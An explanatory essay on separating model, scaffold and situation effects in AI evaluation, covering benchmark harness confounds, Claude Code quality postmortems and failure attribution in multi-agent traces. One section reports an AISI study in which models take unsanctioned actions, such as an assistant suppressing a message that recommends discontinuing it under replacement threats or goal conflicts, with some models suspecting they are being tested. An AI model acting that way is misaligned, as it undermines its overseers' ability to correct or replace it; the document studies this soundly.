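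Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. Of the 92-point difference, 55 points separate the two models under Standard, and the other 37 come from then switching Astra to the adapter and a different reasoning setting. A crossed design would also need Sol's score under the adapter on the same games. Without it, nobody can calculate the interaction or how much of the 92 points a change of model would explain with the adapter held fixed. OpenAI's 38.3% is not a substitute, because it comes from the public set of games and OpenAI's own harness.

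*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a reporting framework that divides an agent's performance into Model, Scaffold and World Reference. It responds to claims that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, where the result can depend on how someone broke the problem into smaller goals, what outside information was available and whether the system could check its steps with a proof assistant such as Lean. Its reporting template has four headings: identity, policy, budget and trace. An audit using this template found that the public reports it covered omit information needed to distinguish the model's contribution from the support around it. A completed template would show other researchers which conditions to vary, but would not itself separate the contributions.

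### Changing the situation

A scaffold can stay the same while the situation changes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how 12 features of the environment affect unsanctioned behaviour, which it defines as actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions. In one scenario, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

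Six of the features are "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. They include a threat to replace the AI, a conflict between its goals and those of the people it works for, and human review of its actions. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions not to do things people would disapprove of. The researchers built 11 test environments, set the features randomly and independently to avoid confounding, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

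They analysed the results with Bayesian generalised linear models. In these the probability of unsanctioned behaviour is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

where b is a baseline for the particular model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of setting feature i to the value Fᵢ. "Bayesian" means that the analysis starts with a prior distribution over these effects and updates it with the data, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

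The effects are differences in log-odds, so exponentiating them gives odds ratios. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving the AI an explicit goal or introducing a goal conflict each changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a rate of 2% to about 3%, or a rate of 50% to 60%. When one of these two features had a clear effect on a given model in a given environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about whether to act independently or consult people, also had relatively large effects. It made little difference whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything, which is some evidence against the view that the models were calculating consequences.

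Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare at first that the researchers had to redesign the environments to produce it. This creates a risk of circular analysis. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had no effect, because she stopped adjusting when the rate with the threat happened to be high. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each redesign on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. This protects the comparison between features, but it doesn't make the environments typical of real use. Some models' outputs also included suspicions of being tested.

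To compare the strategic features with the others as groups, the researchers measured how much each group improved the fit of the model. Let A′ be the improvement from the strategic features alone, B′ from the other features alone and C′ from all 12. The strategic share is

(A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′

If A′ = 60, B′ = 50 and C′ = 100, the share is 0.55. This is the strategic group's Shapley value divided by the total. The Shapley value is the average of what the group adds if it comes first (A′) and what it adds if it comes second (C′ − B′). The share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most models. But it covers only the variation that these 12 features explain, and a different choice of features could have changed it, as AISI acknowledges.

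The formula for P also omits interactions between features, so it would miss a threat that matters only when nobody reviews the AI's actions. Features clearly interacted with models, since irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's.

According to AISI's summary, the results support the view that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is rightly more cautious. In one environment, three recent Claude models almost never disobeyed a request to send an urgent email unless there was a goal conflict, in which case they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending it. The experiment shows that the conflict changed their behaviour, but a careful assistant might also ask for clarification when people disagree.

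### Is safety a property of the model?

If scaffolds and situations change behaviour this much, it may be a mistake to call a model safe or unsafe. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about safety make sense only in a particular context. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm comes from the web page or attachment that it asks the recipient to open. The model that writes the email doesn't see the page or attachment, so the only way it could refuse all phishing requests is to refuse to write emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses, have to be outside the model.

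In a crossed design, this is a claim about interaction. An email that is harmless in a marketing campaign does a lot of harm in a fraud, so the model has no single effect on safety. The argument is convincing for this kind of misuse, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to accidents and to systems that exploit flaws in their goals. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context.

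Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use. A stronger version of this reply is that a model can have dispositions that persist across scaffolds. If one model leaks confidential data more often than another in every scaffold tested, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the models, even though the harm depends on who receives the data.

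A crossed design can test this directly by measuring leaks instead of correct answers. The early evidence is mixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which Starace describes as one of the largest controlled studies of the question, tested six frontier models in four deployment configurations. It found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. That suggests some persistence, although a small average effect can hide larger effects in opposite directions. The consistent effect of goal conflicts in the AISI study also suggests a general disposition, but that study varied the situation and the model, not the scaffold.

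A test of persistence also needs to compare how often the behaviour occurs, as well as how the models rank. Suppose two models leak data in 1% and 2% of runs under one scaffold, and in 10% and 20% under another. The first model is safer under both, so the ranking is enough for a company choosing between them. But both models leak ten times as often under the second scaffold, and a safety test under the first would not have revealed that.

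## Inferring causes from the records of deployed services

A company with a live service can rarely run every model under every scaffold on its customers' requests. It does have records of what each customer asked, which configuration answered and whether anyone complained. These records cover far more cases than a benchmark, but the configurations were usually not assigned at random.

### Conditions for a causal comparison

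Suppose half of the retailer's tickets are hard, and its router sends 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones to a stronger, more expensive model. The table gives the share of tickets that each model handles correctly.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tickets | 98% | 95% |
| Hard tickets | 80% | 60% |
| All the tickets it received | 82% | 92% |

The strong model is better on both types of ticket but looks about ten points worse overall, because most of its tickets are hard. The retailer can correct for this by comparing the models within each level of difficulty and then averaging over the mix of all tickets. If X is the model, Y = 1 a correct outcome and Z the difficulty,

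P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = sum over z of P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

This gives 89% if the strong model handled everything and 77.5% if the weak one did.

The formula is correct only if the records include every common cause of the routing and the outcome. If the log records a ticket's category but not its difficulty, the comparison is still biased, because the strong model gets the harder tickets within each category. Logging the router's score for each ticket removes this bias when the score alone decides the routing, but there is no such score when customers choose the model themselves.

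Both models must also have handled tickets of every type, a condition that statisticians call overlap or positivity. If the router sends every hard ticket to the strong model, the records contain nothing about how the weak model handles hard tickets, however many tickets there are. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from the easy tickets. Sending a small random share of tickets to the other model would provide the missing records and remove the confounding in that share.

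Finally, the configuration that one ticket gets must not affect the outcome of another. Suppose the retailer gives half its tickets a setting that makes the model reason for longer. These tickets still fail 5% of the time, but they occupy the shared servers, so some of the other tickets time out and that group's failure rate rises from 5% to 8%. The setting then appears to reduce failures by three percentage points, when it has only increased them in the other group. The same problem develops more slowly with coding agents, because one session's bad edit becomes part of the code that the next session works on.

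### Comparing two changes over time

Some changes reach one product and leave another alone. Suppose complaints rise from 2.0% to 3.5% of users in the changed product, and from 1.0% to 1.2% in the unchanged one. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(3.5 − 2.0) − (1.2 − 1.0) = 1.3 percentage points

The two products can start with different complaint rates, and anything that raised both rates equally cancels out. The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the changed product's complaint rate would also have risen by 0.2 points without the change. Nobody can observe this directly, but it is more believable if the two rates moved together in earlier months. It is less believable if a news story prompted users of the changed product to report problems they would otherwise have ignored.

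The assumption also depends on whether the rise is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. Complaints in the unchanged product rose by a fifth. If the other product's complaint rate had risen by the same proportion without the change, it would have reached 2.4%, and the change added only 1.1 percentage points.

Companies often release a change in stages, which gives analysts a comparison group at each stage but also makes it easy to pick the wrong one. Suppose a change reaches Europe in week 3 and North America in week 5. It raises complaints by one point in its first week and by another point each week after that, and nothing else affects complaints. North America is a good comparison for Europe in weeks 3 and 4. In week 5, an analyst might compare North America with Europe, since nothing new was released in Europe that week. But complaints rise by one point in both regions, so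 the estimated effect is zero even though the change is harming customers in both. Comparing North America with a region that has not yet received the change would avoid this error.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026 were a staggered release of this kind. Anthropic's postmortem also gives when each change ended and which models it affected.

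| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching bug that cleared old reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System-prompt line limiting the length of responses | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change did not affect users who set the effort level themselves, and the bug did not affect sessions that were never idle for an hour. Two of the changes overlapped for almost two weeks, and none was in effect between 10 and 16 April. Complaint rates for each group of users, with the unaffected API as the comparison product, would have allowed a good difference-in-differences study, but the postmortem does not give them. It says that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither internal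 use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug harder to reproduce. One was a server-side test of message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. This is a failure of overlap, because the conditions in which the bug appeared hardly ever occurred in the engineers' sessions. The faulty code had already passed human and automated review and several layers of tests, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic believes that the bug also explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, because it dropped old reasoning and so prevented the service from reusing input it had already processed.

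Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the length limit. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. On one evaluation, the limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. Removing a line is an intervention, so routing and user mix can't explain the drop. However, Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error, and anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop.

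Anthropic says the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the 3% is its effect with those changes in place, and the effect could be smaller under the old prompt. The line also explains few of the spring's complaints, because it was live for only four days near the end.

The effort setting was a different sort of problem because Anthropic had largely answered the causal question before anyone complained. Its tests before the release had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster. The company judged that most users would prefer this, but user feedback later showed that they did not.

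### Infrastructure bugs in 2025

The Anthropic postmortem of September 2025 describes three bugs that left very different traces in the records. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour of 31 August the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with a change that looked ordinary. The change would probably have been harmless without the routing error, so the two causes interacted in much the same way as the prompt line and the wrong date.

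The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. One user could accurately report a bad week while a colleague accurately reported no problems. An analyst who treated each request as an independent observation would greatly overestimate how much information the requests provided.

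The second bug was much easier to recognise because few other explanations would fit its symptoms. On 25 August, a faulty configuration on some servers began inserting unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The bug affected only Anthropic's own API, so customers who used the same models through other cloud platforms would have been a natural comparison group.

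The third was a fault in the compiler that translates the model's code for Google's TPU chips. It could drop the most probable next token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault appeared or not depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so trying to observe it could change the outcome.

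Anthropic confirmed this fault on Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, its evidence was user reports that fitted the bug. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. That was sensible, but reversing a change for all users at once stops the harm without showing what caused it. The main fixes for the three bugs also came on 2 and 4 September, so a fall in complaints that week could not have shown which fix was responsible.

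Better records would have been of limited help because the company's privacy rules restrict when engineers can read conversations that users haven't reported. Its evaluations also failed to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### An audit of one user's sessions

Customers have records too. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reported on a complaint by Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, who backed it with an analysis of Claude Code session logs. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, and the full text is available as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

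The audit found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without reading it. It read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The audit attributed this to a software update that hid the model's reasoning from users, affecting 1.5% of reasoning blocks on 5 March and all of them by 12 March.

The audit's figures don't support that explanation. The audit estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a data field, because the two had been closely correlated when both were visible. By this estimate, the median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after the update had reached everyone. Most of the decline therefore came before the update, and reasoning did not get shorter afterwards. The number of files read per edit had also fallen to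 2.8 by the week of 16 February.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in the Hacker News thread *Issue* that the update changed only what users could see. He suggested two other causes, the lower default effort and adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons. Adaptive thinking became the default when Opus 4.6 launched, which Cherny dated to 9 February. That date fits the audit's timing better than any of the three changes in the postmortem, which doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause.

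The user's work had also changed. He ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and more than five, sometimes more than ten, across ten projects in March. The audit counts 1,498 API requests in February and 119,341 in March. It acknowledges that he expanded his work but attributes much of the increase in requests to the model's mistakes. There is also much less data from the good period. The 72 edits to unread files in that period were 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,200, compared with about 15,000 in the bad period.

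A commenter on Hacker News proposed another confounder. The user's agents had merged 191,000 lines of code in a weekend, and the resulting code may have been so tangled that any model would have done worse on it. One of the audit's most striking figures is also weaker evidence than it looks. A script that detects phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user wrote it because he had started to see those phrases. The earlier count may be zero only because nothing was counting them.

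InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the audit's symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, although the postmortem doesn't verify every claim. The symptoms do fit, since lower effort and lost reasoning would both make an agent more careless. The timing fits much less well, because most of the fall in reading happened before 4 March, when the first of the three changes took effect. Something else must have caused that earlier fall, whether adaptive thinking, the change in workload or both.

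In another Hacker News comment, Cherny, who posts as bcherny, discussed five transcripts from a different user. The company's records showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The turns in which Claude made up facts contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This suggests that the lack of reasoning caused the errors, but the model itself determined when to reason. It may have skipped reasoning when it had no way of working out the answer, in which case more reasoning would not have helped.

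Cherny suggested a temporary setting that forces a fixed reasoning budget. One user reported a huge improvement and another kept getting poor answers, but neither compared the same tasks with and without the setting. Anthropic could learn much more by assigning the setting at random.

It can even be unclear from such records which model produced a result. InfoQ describes complaints that Claude Code hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect, which they can see only in detailed logs. A user may therefore blame Opus for a bad result that Haiku produced.

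### Attributing a change to changed mechanisms

A failure rate can rise because the system got worse or because customers brought it harder work. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's head of growth said usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its subscription plans. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to divide such a change among its sources.

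Their method starts from a causal graph, which states the direct causes, or parents, of each variable. The joint distribution is then a product of mechanisms, one for each variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = product over j of P(Xⱼ | parents of Xⱼ)

The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and uses Shapley values to measure each mechanism's effect on the outcome.

Suppose the retailer's share of hard tickets rises from 20% to 40% between spring and summer. Over the same period, failures rise from 2% to 3% on easy tickets and from 10% to 20% on hard ones. The overall failure rates are:

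| | Spring handling | Summer handling |
|---|---|---|
| Spring mix of tickets | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Summer mix of tickets | 5.2% | 9.8% |

The change in the mix adds 1.6 points if it comes first and 3.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2.5 points. The remaining 3.7 points go to the change in handling. This resembles a crossed experiment, but the retailer observed only two of the four rates, 3.6% and 9.8%. It has to calculate the other two, and to do so it must assume that either mechanism could have changed without the other.

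Estimates of a mechanism always differ a little between two samples, even when the mechanism hasn't changed. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether a variable still depends on the period once its parents in the causal graph are known. If it doesn't, they can set that variable's contribution to zero.

In simulations with two to five variables and a linear outcome, linear regression recovered contributions close to the true ones. A more flexible method, gradient-boosted trees, did worse, and its errors grew with the size of the change. The researchers also applied the approach to incomes in 1994 US census data, comparing men with women instead of two periods. Using only education, occupation and income, they attributed nearly all of the difference in average income to men and women with the same education having different occupations. The effect of anything left out, such as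 hours worked, would have been credited to one of these three variables. They say that the approach needs a causal graph, which the data may not determine, and that how well it works with a wrong graph needs more research.

Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, improved how the unobserved combinations are estimated. Take the summer mix with spring handling. One approach applies the spring failure rates to the summer mix, which gives 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. The other reweights the spring tickets to resemble the summer mix, counting each hard ticket 0.4/0.2 = 2 times and each easy one 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times, which also gives 5.2%. Their estimator combines the two:

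average of g(X) over summer tickets + average of a(X) × (Y − g(X)) over spring tickets

where g is the predicted failure rate, a the weight and Y the actual outcome. If g wrongly puts the failure rate on hard tickets at 5%, the first term falls to 3.2%. The second term is then 0.2 × 2 × (10% − 5%) = 2%, which brings the total back to 5.2%. The estimate is correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct.

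No estimator can make up for missing overlap. If the retailer starts selling furniture in summer, its spring records can't show how the old system would have handled furniture tickets. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues also assume that no unrecorded factor changed between the periods and affected both the tickets and the outcome.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) applies the idea to machine-learning systems, where a mechanism can be a piece of software. For example, if a data-processing job fails and sends empty values to a model, the mechanism that produces the model's inputs has changed even though the raw data has not. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same Shapley calculation to explain why a model that outlines structures in medical images performs worse in deployment than in training.

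These methods explain changes, so they attribute nothing to a defect that was present in both periods. In the September 2025 case, an analyst who compared 28 August with 31 August would attribute the extra misrouting to the load-balancing change, because the routing error already existed. The analyst would also attribute nothing to the compiler fault, because it was present before the engineers removed the workaround. The methods help identify what to roll back, but not everything that needs repair.

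### Scoring modules with perturbed inputs

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) presents a method for finding the module that fails most often in systems made of several neural networks. The method uses metamorphic relations, rules about how a module's output may change when its input is altered, so it doesn't need correct answers to compare with. For example, if a tester adds artificial fog to a photograph, an object detector may miss some objects but should not report new ones.

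The software runs the system on the original input and the altered one, and records what every module did. Let Zᵢ = 1 if module i breaks any of its rules. The system counts as failing if at least one module does so. Then

FCᵢ = share of failing tests in which Zᵢ = 1
αᵢ = FCᵢ / sum of all the FC scores

Suppose the first module breaks a rule in 80 of 100 failing tests and the second in 60, including 40 in which both do. Their scores are 80/140 = 0.57 and 60/140 = 0.43. In those 40 tests, the second module might have failed only because the first gave it a bad input, or it might have failed anyway. The scores are the same either way, but repairing the first module would prevent both failures only in the first case.

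The published algorithm makes this worse by also adding a point when a module runs on only one of the two versions of the input. If the detector misses a speed sign in the fog, the module that reads speed signs doesn't run and gets a point for the detector's mistake. The definition of failure is also questionable, because a module can break a rule without affecting the final output, and a system that gives the same wrong answer twice passes.

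Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the method on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector passes certain objects to five specialised classifiers. The detector had the highest score under all ten types of image corruption they report. That ranking may be right, but the scores don't fit the method's definition, under which they should be shares that add up to 1 for each type of corruption. They add up to 0.85 for fog and about 0.10 for impulse noise.

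They also used the method to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers, and the estimates were within two percentage points of the true values. They say the estimates let them identify the worst classifier, a network of their own design with an estimated accuracy of 81.3%. But by the true accuracies in the same table, VGG16 was the worst, at 79.8% compared with 80.0% for their own network.

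Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their scores as correlational and leave interventions on the modules to future work. They argue that the scores could approximate causal influence if the rules covered all the relevant behaviour. Even complete rules would not separate a module's own errors from those it inherits through its inputs, unless the rules also checked each module on inputs known to be good. The method would also need changes for language-model agents, because Chowdhury and D'Souza made every run deterministic. An agent that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same input, so it would break some rules for reasons unrelated to the alteration.

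## Identifying the responsible agent from a transcript

A multi-agent system leaves a transcript, or trace, of its messages, actions and tool results. After a failed run, an engineer usually reads it to find which agent went wrong and at which step. This is slow when a run has a hundred steps, and since 2025 researchers have tried using language models to do it. To measure how well the models do, the researchers first need to decide what counts as the right answer.

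### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, supplied the definition that most later work uses. It covers systems in which one agent acts at a time. Let τ be the trace of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, adjust what follows, and call the result τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

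Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one is the answer.

Here is a five-step version of the retailer's wrongful refund:

1. The router notes that the request looks eligible.
2. The refunds agent queries the database without giving the order number.
3. The database returns the delivery date of the replacement item.
4. The refunds agent approves the refund without checking which item the date belongs to.
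5. A payments agent, which pays every approved refund, sends $180.

Suppose a more careful note, a complete query or a check at step 4 would each have stopped the refund. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are then all decisive errors, and the rule selects step 1, which assigns responsibility to the router. But the test doesn't distinguish between the three errors. If the refunds agent had queried the database before the router wrote its note, with the same effects, the rule would have assigned responsibility to the refunds agent. Choosing the earliest error is a reasonable convention for a benchmark that needs one answer per failure, but it doesn't show which mistake mattered most.

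The definition is also unclear about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting step 1 also corrects steps 2 and 4. The first mistake in a run would then always be decisive (as long as the task was possible), even if the agents would have recovered from it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step. On that reading, if either the note or the date would have been enough for the refunds agent to approve the refund, correcting step 1 or step 2 alone does not change the outcome, and only step 4 is decisive.

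### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent generated 126 of the systems, each for a single task. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, which produced 58 of the failed runs. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of realistic questions.

For each run, three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and explained their choice. This took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

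The researchers then gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and tried three procedures. In the first, the model read the whole transcript at once. In the second, it read step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, a binary search, it repeatedly judged which half of the remaining transcript contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

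| Procedure | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The procedure that was best at naming the agent was therefore worse than chance at naming the step, and even the best procedure for naming the step beat chance by less than three percentage points. Step accuracy fell to almost zero in the longest Magentic-One runs, which had around 100 steps or more. An approximate answer can still save an engineer time. When the model read the whole transcript of a Magentic-One run at once, its answer was within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time.

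The judgements were also more useful in aggregate. All three procedures correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures. That could help a developer decide what to improve first, although a judge might get this right just by favouring the agents that act most often.

### From flat logs to dependency graphs

These are 2025 results, and later methods do much better. Several first reconstruct how information moved through the run. A transcript shows that step 4 came after step 2, but not whether step 4 used anything from step 2. A dependency graph has an arrow from each step to the later steps that rely on it, so a judge can trace a wrong answer back to the step where the error entered.

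*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, a method that divides a run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. A language model then writes a goal and acceptance criteria for each subtask. CHIEF works backwards to find subtasks that fell short of these, narrows the search to agents and then to steps, and discards errors that came from upstream or that the system later corrected.

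Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, traces the flow of information back from the step where the failure became visible, then forward again to mark where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It searches separately for loops in which agents keep trying something that isn't working, since these need not follow the flow of information. It then uses a language model to judge whether repairing each of at most four candidates would have prevented the failure.

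*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third method, which adds an arrow between two steps only if a language model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one.

The table gives the share of decisive steps that each method identified correctly on Who&When. The DCFA figures are for the best of six models on each set.

| Method | Given the correct answer to the task? | Hand-built system | Generated systems |
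|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step (2025) | No | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| CHIEF | No | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | No | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF | Yes | 29.3% | 52.0% |
| DCFA | Yes | 24.1% | 53.2% |

EMFA has the highest step accuracy in Liao and colleagues' comparison with ten other methods, none of which was given the correct answers. Its lead over CHIEF on the hand-built system is two runs out of 58. Wang and colleagues' results for CHIEF show that an older method, FAMAS, reached 41.4% on that system when given the correct answers. However, FAMAS has to re-run each failed task many times.

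EMFA used GPT-4o, as the 2025 procedures did, so its gains came from the software around the model. CHIEF's ablations show how much its graph contributed. On the generated systems, step accuracy was 13.5% from the raw log, 24.6% with the graph alone and 52.0% with the full method. On the hand-built system, it was 5.2%, 19.0% and 29.3%, but the graph alone lowered accuracy at naming the agent from 50.0% to 37.9%.

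None of these systems used the strongest models available today, so current accuracy may be higher. However, EMFA did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o.

The arrows and repairs in these graphs are a language model's judgements, which the researchers did not check by re-running the systems. Liao and colleagues say so about EMFA. When several repairs look sufficient, EMFA applies preset rules, such as blaming the step that introduced an error rather than the steps that carried it out. These rules are a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a method can score higher by matching the annotators' conventions without identifying causes any more accurately.

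DCFA corrects the steps in order, predicts the outcome after each correction, and credits each step with the improvement its correction adds. Using this single order is a convention, whereas a Shapley value would average over all possible orders. A step's credit therefore depends partly on when it happened.

### What full records add

The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote, but not all of the input it received. In the refund example, such a log would show the refunds agent approving the payment, but it might not show whether the date reached the agent labelled as belonging to the replacement. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the agent misread the label or an earlier part of the system left it out.

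In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from these logs. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. It records each agent's full input and configuration, the tool results and the system's design.

The main judge was a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps. With only the outputs, it named the correct agent in 54% of runs and the correct step in 17%. With full records, it reached 66% and 30%. The reported 76% improvement in step accuracy is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. Removing the inputs alone cut step accuracy to 19%, a larger drop than removing the information about configuration and design, which cut it to 23%.

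Better records help a lot, but the judge still named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. The judge had also been given the correct answer to the task, and without it, step accuracy was 26%. In Magentic-One, it located only 8% of the decisive steps that came early in a run, compared with 52% of the late ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effects until much later.

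People find the task hard as well. The researchers measured agreement between their three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Before any discussion, agreement between annotators (α) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers also say that they divided the runs among the annotators in that first round, so it is unclear how many runs these figures cover.

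TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently. It is the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails

This would almost never apply if read strictly, because an agent that samples its words at random could always recover by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore consider what each agent is supposed to do. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error and misses it, the missed check is the decisive step.

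In the refund example, the refunds agent could still have stopped the payment at step 4 by checking the date. Under TraceElephant's definition, the failure is therefore attributed to the refunds agent at step 4, rather than to the router at step 1 as under the earliest-error rule. A judge that was always right by one benchmark's standard would be wrong on this case by the other's.

### When experts disagree

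*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem lies in expecting one right answer. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent systems. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had caused the failure and wrote what the agent should have done instead. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one.

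These figures measure something different from Chen and colleagues' agreement scores, which look better. Suppose two experts each mark three steps in a 30-step log, and two of the steps are the same. They agree on 28 of the 30 steps, but on only two of the four steps that at least one of them marked. The MP-Bench experts also didn't have to choose a single decisive step, so two of them could mark different lists of mistakes and still agree on which mistake mattered most.

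In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them. They also run a language model three times on each log and rank the steps by how often it marks them. The score compares the two rankings:

DCG = sum over ranks k of gain(k) / log₂(k + 1)
nDCG = DCG of the model's ranking / DCG of the best possible ranking

where gain(k) is larger if more experts marked the step at rank k. On one version of this score, which considers the top five steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system and 0.79 on the generated ones. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

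From these results, In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks came from the single-answer assumption, not from the models' limitations. The refund example supports their criticism of the assumption. A judge that named step 2 would have found a decisive error, but Who&When would have marked its answer wrong.

The comparison doesn't establish the rest of the claim, though. MP-Bench differs from Who&When in its logs, labels, models, number of attempts and scoring. An nDCG of 0.44 can't be compared with an accuracy of 14%, because nDCG gives partial credit. Scoring the same answers to the same logs both ways would show how much of the difference comes from the single-answer assumption.

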